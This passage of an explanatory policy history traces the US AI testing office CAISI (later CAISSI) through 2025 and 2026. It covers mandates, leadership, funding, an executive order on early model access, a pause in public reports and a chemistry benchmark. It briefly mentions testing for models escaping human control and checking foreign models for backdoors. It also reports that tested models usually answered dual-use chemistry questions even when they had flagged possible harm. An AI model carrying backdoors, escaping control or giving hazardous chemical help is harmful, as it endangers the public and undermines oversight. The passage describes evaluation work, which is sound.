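In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The complaint fitted the institute badly, since the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had described its job much as Elizabeth Kelly might have. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that people wanted somewhere to find out whether anyone had checked a model and whether it was safe, and that the government would not regulate.

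CAISI's duties closely resembled those in Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, but with some omissions and several additions.

| | The institute under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
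| Risks to test for | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the autonomy of AI systems | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not a separate duty | Assess adversaries' models and track the adoption of foreign systems |
| Other governments | Develop common testing practices with allies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American dominance of international standards |

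The words "such as" allowed CAISI to test whether models could escape human control, but the department gave that risk a lower priority. The centre was to check foreign models for security flaws, covert political influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later.

Opposing foreign regulation was an odd duty for a testing office. It also made the centre's position awkward in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where the European Union's representatives come from the office that enforces its AI law.

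Supporters of the institute stressed continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted Brad Carson, ARI's president, who welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". He thought the remaining problem was giving the centre enough resources and authority. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presented the change as a further sign that the administration put innovation first, although safety evaluations would continue.

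Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the day after the announcement, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory but thought it confirmed a commitment to standards. A month later he was more critical, calling the renaming a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness.

Carson was more accurate about testing, where the mandate changed little. Carvao's reading fits the international duties better, because the office was founded partly to build common practices with allies and the department had told it to argue against some of those allies' laws.

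### The AI Action Plan and work abroad

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, gave the centre more to do. CAISI was to lead evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It was also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. The White House wanted federal agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. This raised the standing of an office that, five months earlier, had expected to lose most of its staff. But any money for the work had to come from Congress.

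NIST later cited the plan when it removed "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium. The National reported that the renamed Artificial Intelligence Consortium would focus on innovation and adoption, continue some of its earlier work and invite new members. Its six task groups would still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

The United States also remained in the International Network and attended its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. For that meeting, the Network published the results of its third joint testing exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The exercise tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests.

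In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United States therefore no longer led the group it had launched a year earlier, but this is weak evidence of a retreat because the members had given it the chair for only one year. Washington was also not alone in disliking the word "Safety", which Britain had replaced with "Security" in the name of its own institute in February 2025. The American and British institutes have since done further joint work, which NIST lists among the centre's output.

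The closest comparison with Paris is the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation, so its most prominent member again came from the White House. That does not show whether any of the centre's testers went with him.

### Directors, money and a place in law

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, who had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, to direct the centre, but removed him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cited a *Washington Post* report that officials had asked Burns to resign once the White House realised where he had worked. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance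 or fully autonomous weapons.

The centre needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for a few companies. If the *Post* was right, the White House had ruled out a candidate with that experience because of a dispute unrelated to testing.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns and resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. In July the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none on 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press report on it.

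The centre's budget was also small for its duties. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CSIS had estimated about the same amount for such institutes in 2024, so there is no clear sign of a cut. But the administration had given the centre more work without a matching increase in funding, and the UK institute's budget was about eight times as large.

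Congress was more supportive of the centre than it had been in 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill to authorise the institute. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, which would stop a later commerce secretary from closing it. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

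Obernolte thought his own bill's figure "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but wanted to settle the amount later.

After committee approval, a bill must still pass the full House and the Senate, and any money it authorises requires a separate appropriation. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that combined legal status for the centre with provisions overriding many state AI laws. That could tie a measure with unanimous support in committee to a much more contentious one.

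### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which AI developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. This arrangement was much like the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Trump put other agencies in charge of it.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it. A developer can then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which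 the developer and the government choose together. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

In the order, Trump told the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, but did not mention CAISI. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May would have had agencies consult NIST's director without going through the secretary, and would have allowed the government 90 days of access instead of 30. The draft gave CAISI no role of its own either.

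The loss was limited, because the new process covers hacking abilities and not the biological and chemical risks the centre also worked on. Biden, too, had assigned classified tests to other agencies and left the institute the unclassified ones. But a company with a powerful new model could now take it to a second place in government, one backed by the NSA's authority.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected instead that the NSA's director helped set the standard and also decided which models met it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would have given NIST, the centre's parent agency, a public role in a mostly secret process.

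The lead agencies' work has been hard to judge from outside. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

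### A partial halt in publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from unnamed sources that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gil (2026) summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Some people in the administration thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

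The instruction mattered because publishing a bad result was one of the few ways the centre could put pressure on a developer, and because customers could use its reports when choosing a product. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

Some publication continued. The centre finished an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, a month after the reported instruction, and NIST published it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Tests of its safeguards and security gave mixed results.

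The centre had done similar work before the order. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Lutnick had told CAISI in 2025 to assess foreign competition, and these reports did so. They were also politically easier to publish than a critical report on an American company's product, which may explain why CAISI released one on a Chinese model's safeguards after it had been told to keep quiet about models in general.

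The centre also kept making agreements with outside organisations. It signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and another with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support the evaluation of AI during federal purchasing. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, the institute and the company Scale AI had already announced an agreement to develop tests together.

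The partnership with Scale produced its first result, DualChem, twenty months later, on 28 October 2026. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. A question about how to make a particular kind of molecule is harder to judge, because a drug developer and a poisoner might both ask it.

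Scale tested about 30 advanced models on the questions. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about two thirds. They usually answered even the questions they had identified as having a possible harmful use. The researchers found no increase in refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

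### From CAISI to CAISSI

By the time Scale released DualChem, the centre had changed its name again. At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He also backed self-regulation by the industry. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) described the new label as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how the public saw AI. *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion article in Talking Points Memo, traced the change to a September executive order.

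The federal government widely adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts considered the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre kept all its existing duties and took on no new focus on superintelligence, whereas the 2025 change had come with new priorities.

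A less visible change in whom the centre's staff report to may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings inconvenient for the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Both outcomes are possible, but the critics' fear is better supported after the June instruction to stop publishing.

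The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but later that month, on 24 November, the centre released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help that an AI model gives people beyond what they could do without it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Researchers often measure uplift by giving one group a model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then comparing how well they do a task. A model can score highly on an exam and still give a novice little practical help, so exam scores alone are a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

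This was close to the institute's original work, because Biden had listed AI's potential to help people make weapons among the dangers in Executive Order 14110. Guidance on how to run a test also avoids the problem that led to the June halt, because the centre does not have to disclose how any company's model performed. The centre is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.
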